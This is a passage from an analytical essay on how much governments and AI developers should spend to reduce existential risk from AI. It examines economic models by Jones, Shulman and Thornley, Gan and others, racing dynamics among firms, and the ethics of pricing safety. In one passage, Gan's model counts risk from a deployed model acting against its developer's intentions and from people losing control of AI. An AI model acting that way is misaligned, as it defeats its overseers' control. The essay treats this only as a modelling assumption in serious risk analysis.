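The recommended plan is no better. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person. Jones himself estimates that people would pay at most 60 percent of one year's GDP to remove all of the removable risk. The plan costs more than twice that and removes only two-thirds of the removable risk.

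The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones sets income over the ten-year period equal to 1, so one year's GDP is a tenth of a unit. He uses this scale correctly when he works out how much risk the spending removes, but he enters the value of life in units of one year's consumption. This value is about 122 rather than 180 because a 40-year-old will have 30 of their remaining 40 years left when the period ends, and because Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year. On the ten-year scale, it should be 12.2.

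Putting 122 into the draft's equation reproduces the 15.8 percent. Putting in 12.2 gives no spending at all. The return on the very first dollar shows why. Risk falls fastest at the start of the curve, at a rate of $\ln 2 \times 0.5\%$ per year's GDP, so the first dollar yields

$$\ln 2 \times 0.005 \times 122 \approx 0.42$$

dollars of benefit. Later dollars yield less. In the draft the same product is ten times larger, about 4.2, which makes the first dollar look like an excellent investment.

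The rough formula has the same problem. If the spending lasts ten years, the value of life is 18 units and the product is 0.18 percent of GDP a year. That would still be about $56 billion, or thirty times the philanthropic total for 2026, but the figure depends on a guess that effectiveness is 0.01.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, came close to identifying this mismatch between total and annual spending when he discussed Jones's work. His slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, restate the rough formula in dollars. Spending per person should equal effectiveness times $100,000, or $1,000 if effectiveness is 0.01. He compared this with Jones's central result of 0.16 × $86,000, or almost $14,000, and put question marks over the 0.01. Some of the gap arises because effectiveness is much higher than 0.01 in the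 central case. But the $1,000 is also a total for the whole period, while Jones's amount recurs every year.

Jones still concludes, in the abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most scenarios. His slides of August 2025 repeat the draft's inputs and results, including the statement that spending a year's GDP cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The abstract doesn't show whether the chapter's equations changed, but Gilson reported the same figures as the draft in January 2026. The justified budget averaged slightly above 8 percent of GDP and was zero in about a third of the runs.

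### When the corrected model gives a positive budget

With the value of life on the ten-year scale and the other central assumptions unchanged, the best budget depends on the starting risk as follows.

| Risk of extinction with no spending | Best yearly budget, draft's formula (% of GDP) | Best yearly budget, corrected (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3 | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8 | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2 | 0 |
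| 3% | 27.4 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 32.6 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 39.5 | 15.8 |

The budget is zero until the risk reaches about 2.4 percent. It then grows quickly, and at a 10 percent risk it reaches 15.8 percent, the figure the draft gives for a 1 percent risk. At a 1 percent risk, spending is justified only if spending a year's GDP would remove more than about 81 percent of the removable risk, whereas Jones's central assumption is 50 percent. In his main set of simulations the risk never exceeds 2 percent, and a rough recalculation gives a zero budget in more than four-fifths of the runs. In another set, where the risk can be as high as 10 percent, about half the runs still give a positive budget.

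The correction therefore overturns the claim that a 1 percent risk is enough, at least if spending is as ineffective as Jones assumes, but it doesn't overturn the case for spending for people who think the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. At 5 percent, the corrected budget is 8.3 percent of GDP. But the model uses the risk over the next ten years, and the researchers' estimates were not limited to that period.

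The finding that optimal spending is zero at a 1 percent risk is also weak evidence that safety work is a poor buy at today's scale. Jones sets the whole curve from a guess about what spending an entire year's GDP would achieve. Because the curve is smooth, that guess also implies that the first $100 billion would lower the risk from 1 percent to about 0.9988 percent. Real returns usually diminish much faster than this curve assumes, so we can infer very little about the first few billions from a guess about trillions.

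In his August slides, Jones says that spending $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP, is straightforward to justify. That is about $294 per American, so at $10 million per life, spending it once would break even if it lowered the risk from 1 percent to 0.997 percent. That reduction is two and a half times what his curve allows, but still tiny. Anyone who thinks $100 billion could remove one three-hundredth of the risk should support the spending, regardless of their view of the model.

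### What people pay to avoid extinction

Multiplying $10 million by the number of people at risk assumes that the death of everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier doubts that public spending reflects this assumption, and she uses asteroid defence as a test case. Like AI, an asteroid could destroy a whole country or kill everyone on Earth, and defence against either protects even people who did not pay for it.

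She roughly estimates that the United States will have spent $3 billion, a generous figure, on planetary defence over about ten years, including a 2022 mission that changed the path of a harmless asteroid. She guesses that this work halved a yearly risk of about 2.4 in a million that an asteroid would wipe out the country or a large part of it. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 lives on average in a population of 340 million, at roughly $0.75 million per life. Jones uses $7.5 million per life.

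A buyer who gets something cheaply may have been willing to pay far more, so $0.75 million measures the value of a life only if further spending would have been equally effective. Chevalier states this assumption and lists reasons why it might fail. Public opinion is also evidence against so low a valuation, since only 9 percent of American adults in a 2023 survey thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. Her comparison is more useful as a forecast than as a valuation. If Congress spends so little on a risk that is well understood and has a known remedy, it is unlikely to spend $310 billion a year on a risk that is not well understood and has no known remedy.

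She also expects countries to let others pay for reducing the risk. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid risk as the United States, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing. The temptation to rely on others is stronger with AI because risky development brings immediate profit. If the United States slowed its own companies to improve safety, a poorer country might use the chance to catch up, which would raise the risk again.

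### Catastrophe prevention as ordinary public safety

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply cost-benefit analysis to a list of actual measures, so they don't need a curve covering the whole economy. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters together. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the combined risk at 17 percent over a century, or about 1.85 percent over a decade. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

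Their package includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, a network that monitors waste water for new diseases, nuclear arms agreements, and research on AI safety and governance. The listed costs add up to $319.6 billion over the decade, which they round up to $400 billion. Up to $10 billion of this is for AI.

They claim that the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match everything we know about ours, and they think the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This estimate is a judgement, and they don't present it as a measurement.

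The rest is arithmetic. At least five of every nine people would die in a global catastrophe, so the package lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people this saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, they are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end of the decade, with a discount rate of 7 percent:

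$$\frac{\$1.27 \text{ trillion}}{1.07^{10}} \approx \$646 \text{ billion}$$

The $400 billion package therefore passes a cost-benefit test. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, and that share alone is worth $517 billion.

In Jones's corrected model, optimal spending is zero at a similar level of risk, because the assumed effect of the money is much smaller. On Jones's curve, $400 billion would cut the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume an effect about twenty times larger. They cover more kinds of catastrophe and start with the most promising measures, so their figure could well be closer to the truth for an initial package of spending. Neither figure is based on data about what such spending has achieved.

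The result also depends on the size of the country. Britain has about a fifth of the American population, and Chevalier notes that European estimates of the value of a statistical life are about half the American ones. The same fall in risk would be worth about $65 billion to Britain, much less than the $400 billion cost. A small country can pass the test only by choosing cheaper measures or sharing the cost with other countries. Shulman and Thornley make the same point about a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition of countries.

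### The average and the last part of the package

A $400 billion package that provides $646 billion in benefits returns an average of about $1.60 per dollar, but part of the package may still cost more than it is worth. If the best half of the spending provides three-quarters of the benefit, that $200 billion buys about $485 billion of safety, and the other $200 billion buys only about $161 billion. The government should then fund only the better half, even though the benefits of the whole package exceed its cost.

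Shulman and Thornley use an example to show why measures that reduce risk can have diminishing returns. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an engineered disease infecting more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak leads to a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The combined risk is 1 percent. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and better monitoring would halve the chance that an outbreak gets out of control. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point. An analyst who credits each with half a point will overestimate the second's benefit.

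One reply is that the calculation was deliberately conservative. Shulman and Thornley think the package would cut the risk by about 0.5 percentage points, not 0.1. At that figure, with a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost. A part of the package could then be one-twentieth as effective as the average and still break even. This reply depends on the larger estimate, which is no easier to check than the smaller one.

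Testing the parts separately gives a better answer. Pandemic measures make up about $300 billion of the listed costs, or $30 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If the measures lowered the yearly chance of a similar pandemic from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, they would be worth $32 billion a year, without counting any larger catastrophe. The benefit would only slightly exceed the cost, but the calculation relies on a kind of event that has already happened.

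The AI part has no such record to support it, but it costs only $10 billion, so it can break even by achieving very little. On the harsh assumptions, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion. The $10 billion therefore breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.0015 points, which is a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. Ord's estimate for AI, 10 percent over a century, implies about 1 percent over a decade if the risk is constant. The $10 billion would need to remove about 1/700 of that. Even if the AI risk is ten times smaller, the money would need to remove only about 1/70 of it. The case for a first $10 billion is therefore much stronger than the case for 1 percent of GDP.

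### Cheaper lives in global health

A donor may object that $10 million is too much to spend to save a life. A common estimate for the charities that GiveWell recommends is about $5,000 per life saved, mostly in poor countries. On that estimate, money that only just passes an American cost-benefit test could save about 2,000 times as many people if it went to those charities, with far less doubt about whether it worked.

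Part of the gap comes from counting only American lives. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves on average, 440 times the charities' figure, but a global catastrophe would kill people everywhere. If the package cuts the chance of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it saves five million lives on average, at $80,000 each. With the 0.5-point cut that Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the cost falls to $16,000 per life, about three times the charities' figure.

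The same comparison for AI alone gives a stricter test than the American one. At $5,000 per life saved, $10 billion spent on global health would save two million people. To match this, AI safety work would have to lower the chance of a five-billion-death catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500. This is 26 times the reduction that the American test requires, and about 4 percent of the AI risk that Shulman and Thornley assume for the decade. Donors will disagree about whether $10 billion could achieve it.

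The objection that charities can save a life for $5,000 is weaker when the spender is a government, for two reasons. Those charities could not spend hundreds of billions of dollars at that rate, because the cheapest opportunities would run out. The objection also applies equally to nearly everything a rich country does for its own citizens' safety, from crash barriers to clean air rules. A cost-benefit test that values a life at $10 million is used to decide whether Americans should pay for a measure that makes them safer, not to find the cheapest way to save a life anywhere in the world. Someone who thinks the American government should look for the cheapest way has an argument for much more foreign aid, whether or not AI is dangerous.

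The objection is much stronger for a private donor who values all lives equally and can give anywhere. Such a donor has no reason to choose AI safety over malaria just because AI safety passes an American cost-benefit test. The donor needs to believe that the particular grant reduces the risk by enough, or that preventing extinction matters for reasons beyond saving the people now alive.

### The weight of future generations

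Longtermists are especially concerned with making humanity's long-term future go well. Many argue that extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent an enormous number of future lives. If they are right, the budgets above are all too small.

Shulman and Thornley have some sympathy with longtermism but think that democratic governments can't base their catastrophe policy on it. Many citizens reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Longtermism would also justify extreme sacrifices today for a minuscule cut in the risk of extinction, because it values the future vastly more than the present. A government might, for example, cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed colonies whose residents never see the rest of the world. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically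 unacceptable, meaning that a democratic government could not adopt it and keep it going, because it would lose its voters' support.

They also think longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Governments now do so little that the most effective ways to save lives in the near term, such as AI safety work and disease monitoring, are often also the best protection against extinction. Once a government has funded these measures, further spending achieves much less.

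The argument is convincing against a policy that gives the future overwhelming weight, but less so against one that gives it some weight. Elected leaders often act on moral reasons that most voters don't share, and voters sometimes come to agree with them. A longtermist can also accept limits on what a government may demand of people living now.

Jones includes a modest version of this weight by adding one future generation the size of today's population. He values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average living American, since newborns have more years ahead of them. This raises the draft's budget from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP, or from zero to about 4.9 percent with the units corrected. Of the draft's twelve sets of assumptions, only this one still gives a positive budget after the correction. At a 1 percent risk, Jones's model therefore justifies spending only if it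 counts future people or if spending reduces the risk more effectively than he assumes.

How much future generations add to the value of preventing extinction depends on what happens after the present danger. If another disaster would soon have killed everyone anyway, preventing this one gains only a few generations. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives an example in which there is a 10 percent chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no extinction risk, and a 10 percent chance that nothing else would have destroyed it on the way. Preventing one extinction is then about 100 times less valuable than if safety afterwards were guaranteed. But if a trillion people might live in a safe future, the future is still not negligible, because a hundredth of a trillion is ten billion, more than the number of people alive today.

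As a compromise, Shulman and Thornley propose counting what living people would pay to benefit future people. They call this altruistic willingness to pay and note that the US Department of Justice has already used something similar. When it assessed a rule on disabled access, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could live and later rebuild. Longtermists who want a larger budget would have to persuade their fellow citizens to pay more.

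## Paying for safety with computing power or slower progress

A larger safety budget doesn't immediately give an AI developer more computing power for safety work. Anthropic, for example, says it secures most of its computing power through multi-year commitments, well before using it. So for now, extra chips for safety experiments have to come from serving customers, which reduces sales, or from building the next model, which also slows development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that this burden of computing power and time is commonly called the "alignment tax".

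### Customers or capability research

In the preprint *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan compares devoting computing power to safety with slowing AI progress. Gan models one developer during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the developer puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research (building stronger models), 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does.

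The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI, and it has two parts. State risk builds up with every month that a model is in use, because each month brings new chances for it to be misused or to act against its developer's intentions. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself. If $F$ is capability, $\dot F$ is the pace of progress and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard, or monthly rate of catastrophe, is

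$$\lambda = \bigl[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\bigr]\,e^{-S}$$

Here $h(F)$ is the state risk per month and $k(F)$ is the step risk per unit of capability. Safety research raises $S$, which lowers both risks from then on. The hazard summed over the takeoff is $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$, so an $H$ of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance.

Slowing research gives the developer more safety knowledge at each level of capability, but it also adds months of state risk there. With Gan's numbers, a month's pause at the start adds about 0.002 to the total hazard and removes about 0.11 from the hazard still ahead. Near the end, a pause does more harm than good, because the model in use is far more dangerous and little hazard remains to be reduced. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that a pause only adds exposure if nobody learns anything during it.

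Gan also limits what customers may lose. In the main case, they can lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about 2.1 months of average service, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. If all the extra safety work comes out of the customers' share at a constant rate, using this full allowance raises the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent and cuts the customers' share to 35.2 percent.

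Suppose the developer then moves one more percentage point of its computing power into safety. Taking the point from research reduces the hazard by 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because slower progress leaves more time for safety knowledge to grow. Research is therefore the better source as long as customers lose less than 25 percent more than they would if the point came from their share.

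The cost of a delay depends on how much additional computing power customers can use after the takeoff, when the developer no longer needs capability research and can release half its computing power. If customers can use all of that half, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent, and a delay postpones both this increase and the better models. If they can use none of it, their share stays at 45 percent and a delay postpones only the better models.

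| Source of the extra point | Customers' share after the takeoff | Services lost (index units) | Fall in total hazard | Fall per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | any | 0.39 | 0.033 | 0.084 |
| Research | 45% | 0.37 | 0.041 | 0.111 |
| Research | 63.5% | 0.49 | 0.041 | 0.084 |
| Research | 95% | 0.66 | 0.041 | 0.062 |

Safety work can use computing power that customers would otherwise have now, or it can slow research. Customers lose the same amount either way if they will have 63.5 percent of the computing power after the takeoff. If they will have less, they lose less from slower research. With a larger share, they would lose more from the delay, so giving up some computing power now is better for them.

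The 63.5 percent threshold depends heavily on Gan's assumption that the value of customer services grows with the square root of their quantity. If it grows with the fourth root, research is always the cheaper source. If it grows with the three-quarters power, the threshold falls to 43 percent and customers are always the cheaper source. A larger allowance for lost services favours slowing research, because each further cut hurts customers more. Above an allowance of about 30 percent, slowing research is cheaper even if customers could use all the computing power it releases.

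Which source is cheaper also depends on how much of its computing power the developer already uses for research. Taking a percentage point of computing power from a large research programme causes little delay, so research is always the cheaper source once it uses more than 64 percent. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. This favours slowing research, but the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64 percent.

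### What the extra safety work achieves

With no extra safety work, Gan's main scenario has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Devoting 14.8 percent of computing power to safety throughout lowers it to 58 percent. Using most of the same allowance at the beginning, when more than a third of computing power goes to safety, lowers it to 51 percent without delaying any model. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. Letting the developer slow research as well improves these results by less than one percentage point at this allowance.

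These figures come from an assumed scenario in a single-author preprint and are not estimates of the real danger. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also judged that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. The model assumes that safety research works, so it can't provide evidence for that. It is more useful for comparing ways to get the research done, such as giving it more computing power or slowing progress.

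The model also takes the limit on lost services as given, so it is a cost-effectiveness analysis and can't show whether 11.5 percent is the right limit. Tripling the limit lowers the remaining risk from 51 to 34 percent, even if customers could use all the released computing power. At $10 million per statistical life, that 17-point reduction would be worth $1.7 million to each person, about twenty times average yearly output per American. The $10 million figure is unreliable for risks this large, but the benefit exceeds yearly output by so much that anyone who believes the 75 percent figure should want a much higher limit.

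### Why a developer's valuation is too low

In Gan's model, a single developer follows a regulator's plan, but real developers make their own. Their interests may be close to the public's when it comes to ordinary faults, since customers avoid unreliable products. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, but argues that AI companies neglect research into catastrophic risks.

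One reason is that a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would be worth $1 billion to its shareholders as owners. At $10 million per life, it would be worth $3.4 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States. If the work cost $2 billion, the company would lose money on it, even though it would be worth 1,700 times that amount to the country.

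In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of finishing first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of disaster but slows the firm down. In the model, if the same total resources are spread across more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of disaster rises.

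When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

In an invented example, winning brings a firm $100 billion if all goes well, a catastrophe costs it $300 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whoever wins. The expected value of winning is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −$20 billion. But if the firm stays out of the race, a rival wins and the firm still faces an expected loss of $90 billion. Entering with a 10 percent chance of winning reduces this loss to $83 billion. Entering is better for the firm unless it raises the chance of catastrophe by more than about 2.3 percentage points.

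More resources always bring AGI sooner in this model, but their effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra computing power can make the race safer because firms can do more safety work while also moving faster. Restricting computing power could therefore increase risk in a concentrated industry.

Economists disagree about the effect of extra competitors. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that the danger arises once there are at least two competitors, but that adding more makes them less reckless. In that earlier model, a disaster happens if the firms' activity passes an unknown threshold, and the most reckless firm determines which levels of activity can last. Competition is dangerous in both models, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether to keep the number of firms small.

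### A careful developer on its own

Even a developer that put the right value on safety would control only part of the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the takeoff scenario to three equal developers. They compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any one of them ruins all three. The table gives the approximate effect of waiting one month at racing speed, as a percentage of a waiting developer's expected earnings.

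| Effect on a developer that waits | It waits alone | All three wait |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from lower risk | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| Loss from later profits | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Loss from worse odds of winning | 2.5 | 0 |
| Net effect | about 0 | about +8 |

In a race among three developers, one that waits alone gains about as much as it loses, so it has no reason to slow down. Its waiting would still help both rivals and the public by making a catastrophe less likely. If all three waited together, the risk would fall three times as much and nobody's odds of winning would change.

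The near-zero result in the table is built into the model, because Gan set the strength of the competition so that developers would choose the assumed racing speed. The table shows what must be true for developers to race when the danger is this high, but it isn't evidence that these conditions hold.

Suppose one of the three developers cares about everyone and stops work completely, giving up its entire business. If its rivals carry on as before, total hazard falls by a third and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75 to 60 percent. Under a common rule on speed, the takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18 and the risk would be 4.1 percent. A careful developer may therefore do more good by spending its next dollar on getting such a rule than on slowing itself. Bueno de Mesquita makes the related point in UChicago News that firms may support regulation partly because common constraints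 relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals.

A rule that only set how much computing power goes to safety would achieve much less. If every developer had to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety but could still choose its speed, the risk in Gan's racing scenario would fall only to 53.6 percent. However, the 69-month plan maximises the developers' joint payoff, which excludes what customers and everyone else lose during the extra 51 months. A plan that included those losses might be considerably faster.

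One developer's restraint is more valuable if others follow. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a credible commitment to slower and safer work can lead competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that rivals only partly match the slowdown, and that under some kinds of prize they may not reinforce the restraint at all. Rivals also have to believe the commitment, which is a problem for voluntary pledges such as OpenAI's 2023 promise to dedicate computing power to alignment research.

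Firms can stop racing out of self-interest, without a regulator. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their pace of development at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. In the simplest equilibria, where firms respond only to current conditions, both firms race if the danger is low. If the danger is high, racing is no longer stable, and both advance only as fast as safety research does. At levels in between, either outcome can be stable.

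An agreement could help most in the middle range. Two firms that are level with each other and with safety would both earn more by holding back, but each may race because it expects the other to. Each firm also needs to see what the other is doing. Cooperation is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a cheat can then build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Firms can therefore hold back despite the market rewards that drive a race in Gan's model, provided that the danger is large, shared and visible to them.

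### The case against delay

If advanced AI would cure cancer and heart disease, delaying it by a year also means that some people will die who would otherwise have lived. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks how large a one-time risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for such benefits.

In the working-paper version of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) assumes that AI raises yearly growth from 2 to 10 percent. The largest acceptable risk depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by half if $\gamma$ is 1 and by three-quarters if $\gamma$ is 2. Jones also considers a case in which consumption immediately becomes infinite, and cases in which AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent.

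| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When $\gamma$ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who already live well gain little from more consumption. Longer lives can justify a larger risk because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, so with a 1 percent annual death rate, a person's future is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 25 percent risk of losing all of it brings the value back to 50, so the gamble breaks even without counting the extra income.

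Jones's figures compare using AI now with never using it. His equations can also be used to calculate how much a one-year delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. If $\gamma$ is 2, AI halves deaths and the extinction risk is 10 percent, the delay breaks even if it lowers that risk by about half a percentage point. If AI brought only faster growth, the delay would do almost no net harm, because postponing a possible extinction by a year is worth about as much as the lost growth. The case against delay therefore depends mainly on whether AI would save lives soon after its release.

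Whether a pause is worthwhile also depends on how dangerous AI is and how much people learn while they wait. In Gan's version with a 10 percent starting risk, an initial one-year pause cuts the risk to 3.8 percent, about twelve times the reduction needed to break even, but Gan assumes that safety research is this productive. If the starting risk is only 1 percent, a year's delay must remove almost two-thirds of it to break even. Someone who thinks the danger is small and safety research is slow has good reason to oppose a pause, even if they value safety as highly as anyone else.

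Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until people can make it safer. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to Jones's model. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, its author found that a pause was optimal in certain cases.

Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk, so it doesn't settle the dispute. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate falls, because extinction destroys more of what people value. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because future generations would live longer too. As in his spending model, Jones counts extinction as no worse than the sum of the individual deaths, so anyone who thinks it is worse should accept less risk than the table shows.

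### Whose agreement counts

Jones's calculation maximises total welfare and doesn't account for whether the people at risk have consented. A patient may reasonably accept a 25 percent risk of dying in an operation that could add decades to their life, but a surgeon would not be justified in operating on a whole town without asking the residents just because the average one would benefit.

Many people would disagree. Jones notes that poor people would be more willing to gamble for higher living standards, while rich or very risk-averse people would be less willing. The acceptable risk also depends on what people expect from AI. With $\gamma$ at 2, someone who expects AI to halve the death rate would accept a 10 percent risk, but someone who expects only faster growth would accept at most 5 percent. In slides about this work, Jones suggests that entrepreneurs may not be very risk-averse. If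 so, the people running AI companies would be poor judges of how much risk others would accept.

Supporters of faster progress can reply that people who would die of cancer during a delay haven't agreed to wait either. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks delay needs no justification. But it doesn't give a developer the right to decide for both groups, since the developer has asked neither and would profit from going ahead. A legislature that voted for either course would have a better claim to decide, although children and foreigners would bear the consequences without having had a vote.

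## The objection that some commitments should not be priced

In 1981, the philosopher Mark Sagoff and the policy scholar Steven Kelman argued that many public decisions about pollution and safety involve commitments that people should defend or reject with reasons instead of prices. In the same way, a surgeon who wanted to operate on a whole town would need the residents' consent, and a better estimate of the benefits would not replace it. Neither man thought costs were irrelevant, and the economists who replied were most persuasive against a stricter view than either held.

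### Sagoff's consumers and citizens

Sagoff, in *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981), describes a conference in Lewiston, New York, near a site where the federal government had buried radioactive waste. Parents there had learned of leukaemia among local children. Officials told them that smokers take greater risks than people who live near waste sites, and one speaker suggested that residents who knew the facts would choose to live there in a free market. The parents were furious. They wanted someone to convince them that the sacrifice was legitimate, and an estimate of what they would pay to avoid it did not address whether it was.

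Sagoff explains the misunderstanding by distinguishing two roles that everyone has, consumer and citizen. People try to get what they want for themselves as consumers, but as citizens they pursue what they think is right or best for the community. The two roles often conflict, as they did for Sagoff. He saved $50 by fixing some tickets, then helped vote the corrupt judge out of office. He bought drinks in disposable bottles but urged his state senator to ban them. An analyst who studied only his spending would infer the opposite of his political views. Similarly, someone might use a chatbot for hours every day and still vote for a law against designing chatbots to be addictive.

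Willingness to pay measures how strongly a person wants something, limited by what they can afford. A judgement that something is wrong rests instead on reasons that other people can examine. Paying more for a moral conclusion does not make it correct, and a person who would pay $1,000 to stop a practice may have a worse argument than one who would pay $1. Sagoff quotes two economists who wrote that there is an optimal number of abortions, and that opponents could end abortion if they felt strongly enough to outbid everyone who wanted one. Sagoff replies that the case for abortion has to stand on its merits.

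Sagoff then points out that economists who think policy should be efficient give arguments for their view, and nobody asks them how much they would pay to have it adopted. He sees no reason to treat workers and environmentalists differently when they say what they believe is right. If two groups disagree about whether cost-benefit analysis should decide safety policy, they can only argue about it, because a cost-benefit analysis can't settle the matter when one group rejects the method.

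This point is sound, but it leaves room for cost-benefit analysis. Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, notes that citizens could decide, after debate, to use the method. A legislature might, for example, tell an AI safety institute to spend its budget wherever it prevents the most harm. The choice of method would be political, but the institute could then calculate how to spend the money.

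Sagoff makes several concessions. He is happy to let markets determine how many yo-yos are made, and he accepts cost-effectiveness analysis and that budgets are limited. He also thinks that basing policy only on the ideal of a safe world would be as foolish as reducing environmental law to cost-benefit accounting. But he opposes treating the result of a cost-benefit analysis as final, as industry lawyers tried to do in the American court cases over benzene and cotton dust. He wants legislators to weigh efficiency against moral and cultural values, then vote.

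Sagoff's division between consumers and citizens is too simple, however. He asked his students about a ski resort that Disney wanted to build in Sequoia National Park. Many said they would visit it, but nearly all said the government should not allow it. He took this as a conflict between their private wants and their public values. Keat points out that a citizen can also think it good for other people to have ski resorts. The students would then face a conflict between two public values, consumption and wilderness.

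The same applies to AI. One voter may want faster progress because it could help strangers with cancer, while another may want a pause mainly for their own safety. Calling safety an ideal and progress a mere want would unfairly prejudge the argument.

### Kelman on duties and prices

Kelman's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981) starts with cases in which the right act seems to have more costs than benefits. In one, two friends are on an Arctic expedition and one is dying. He asks the other to return in ten years and light a candle in his memory, and the friend promises. Nobody else knows about the promise, and the trip would be long and inconvenient. Weighing costs and benefits would count against going, yet few people would say it was wrong to go. In another case, the police frame an innocent man because his conviction will deter thefts. Even if the plan prevents more suffering than it causes,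 most people would condemn it.

An economist might try to rescue the calculation by adding the friend's satisfaction at doing the right thing. Kelman replies that this is circular, because the calculation is meant to determine whether going is right and so can't start by assuming that it is. Counting such feelings would also mean that a lie could be right only because the liar felt no guilt.

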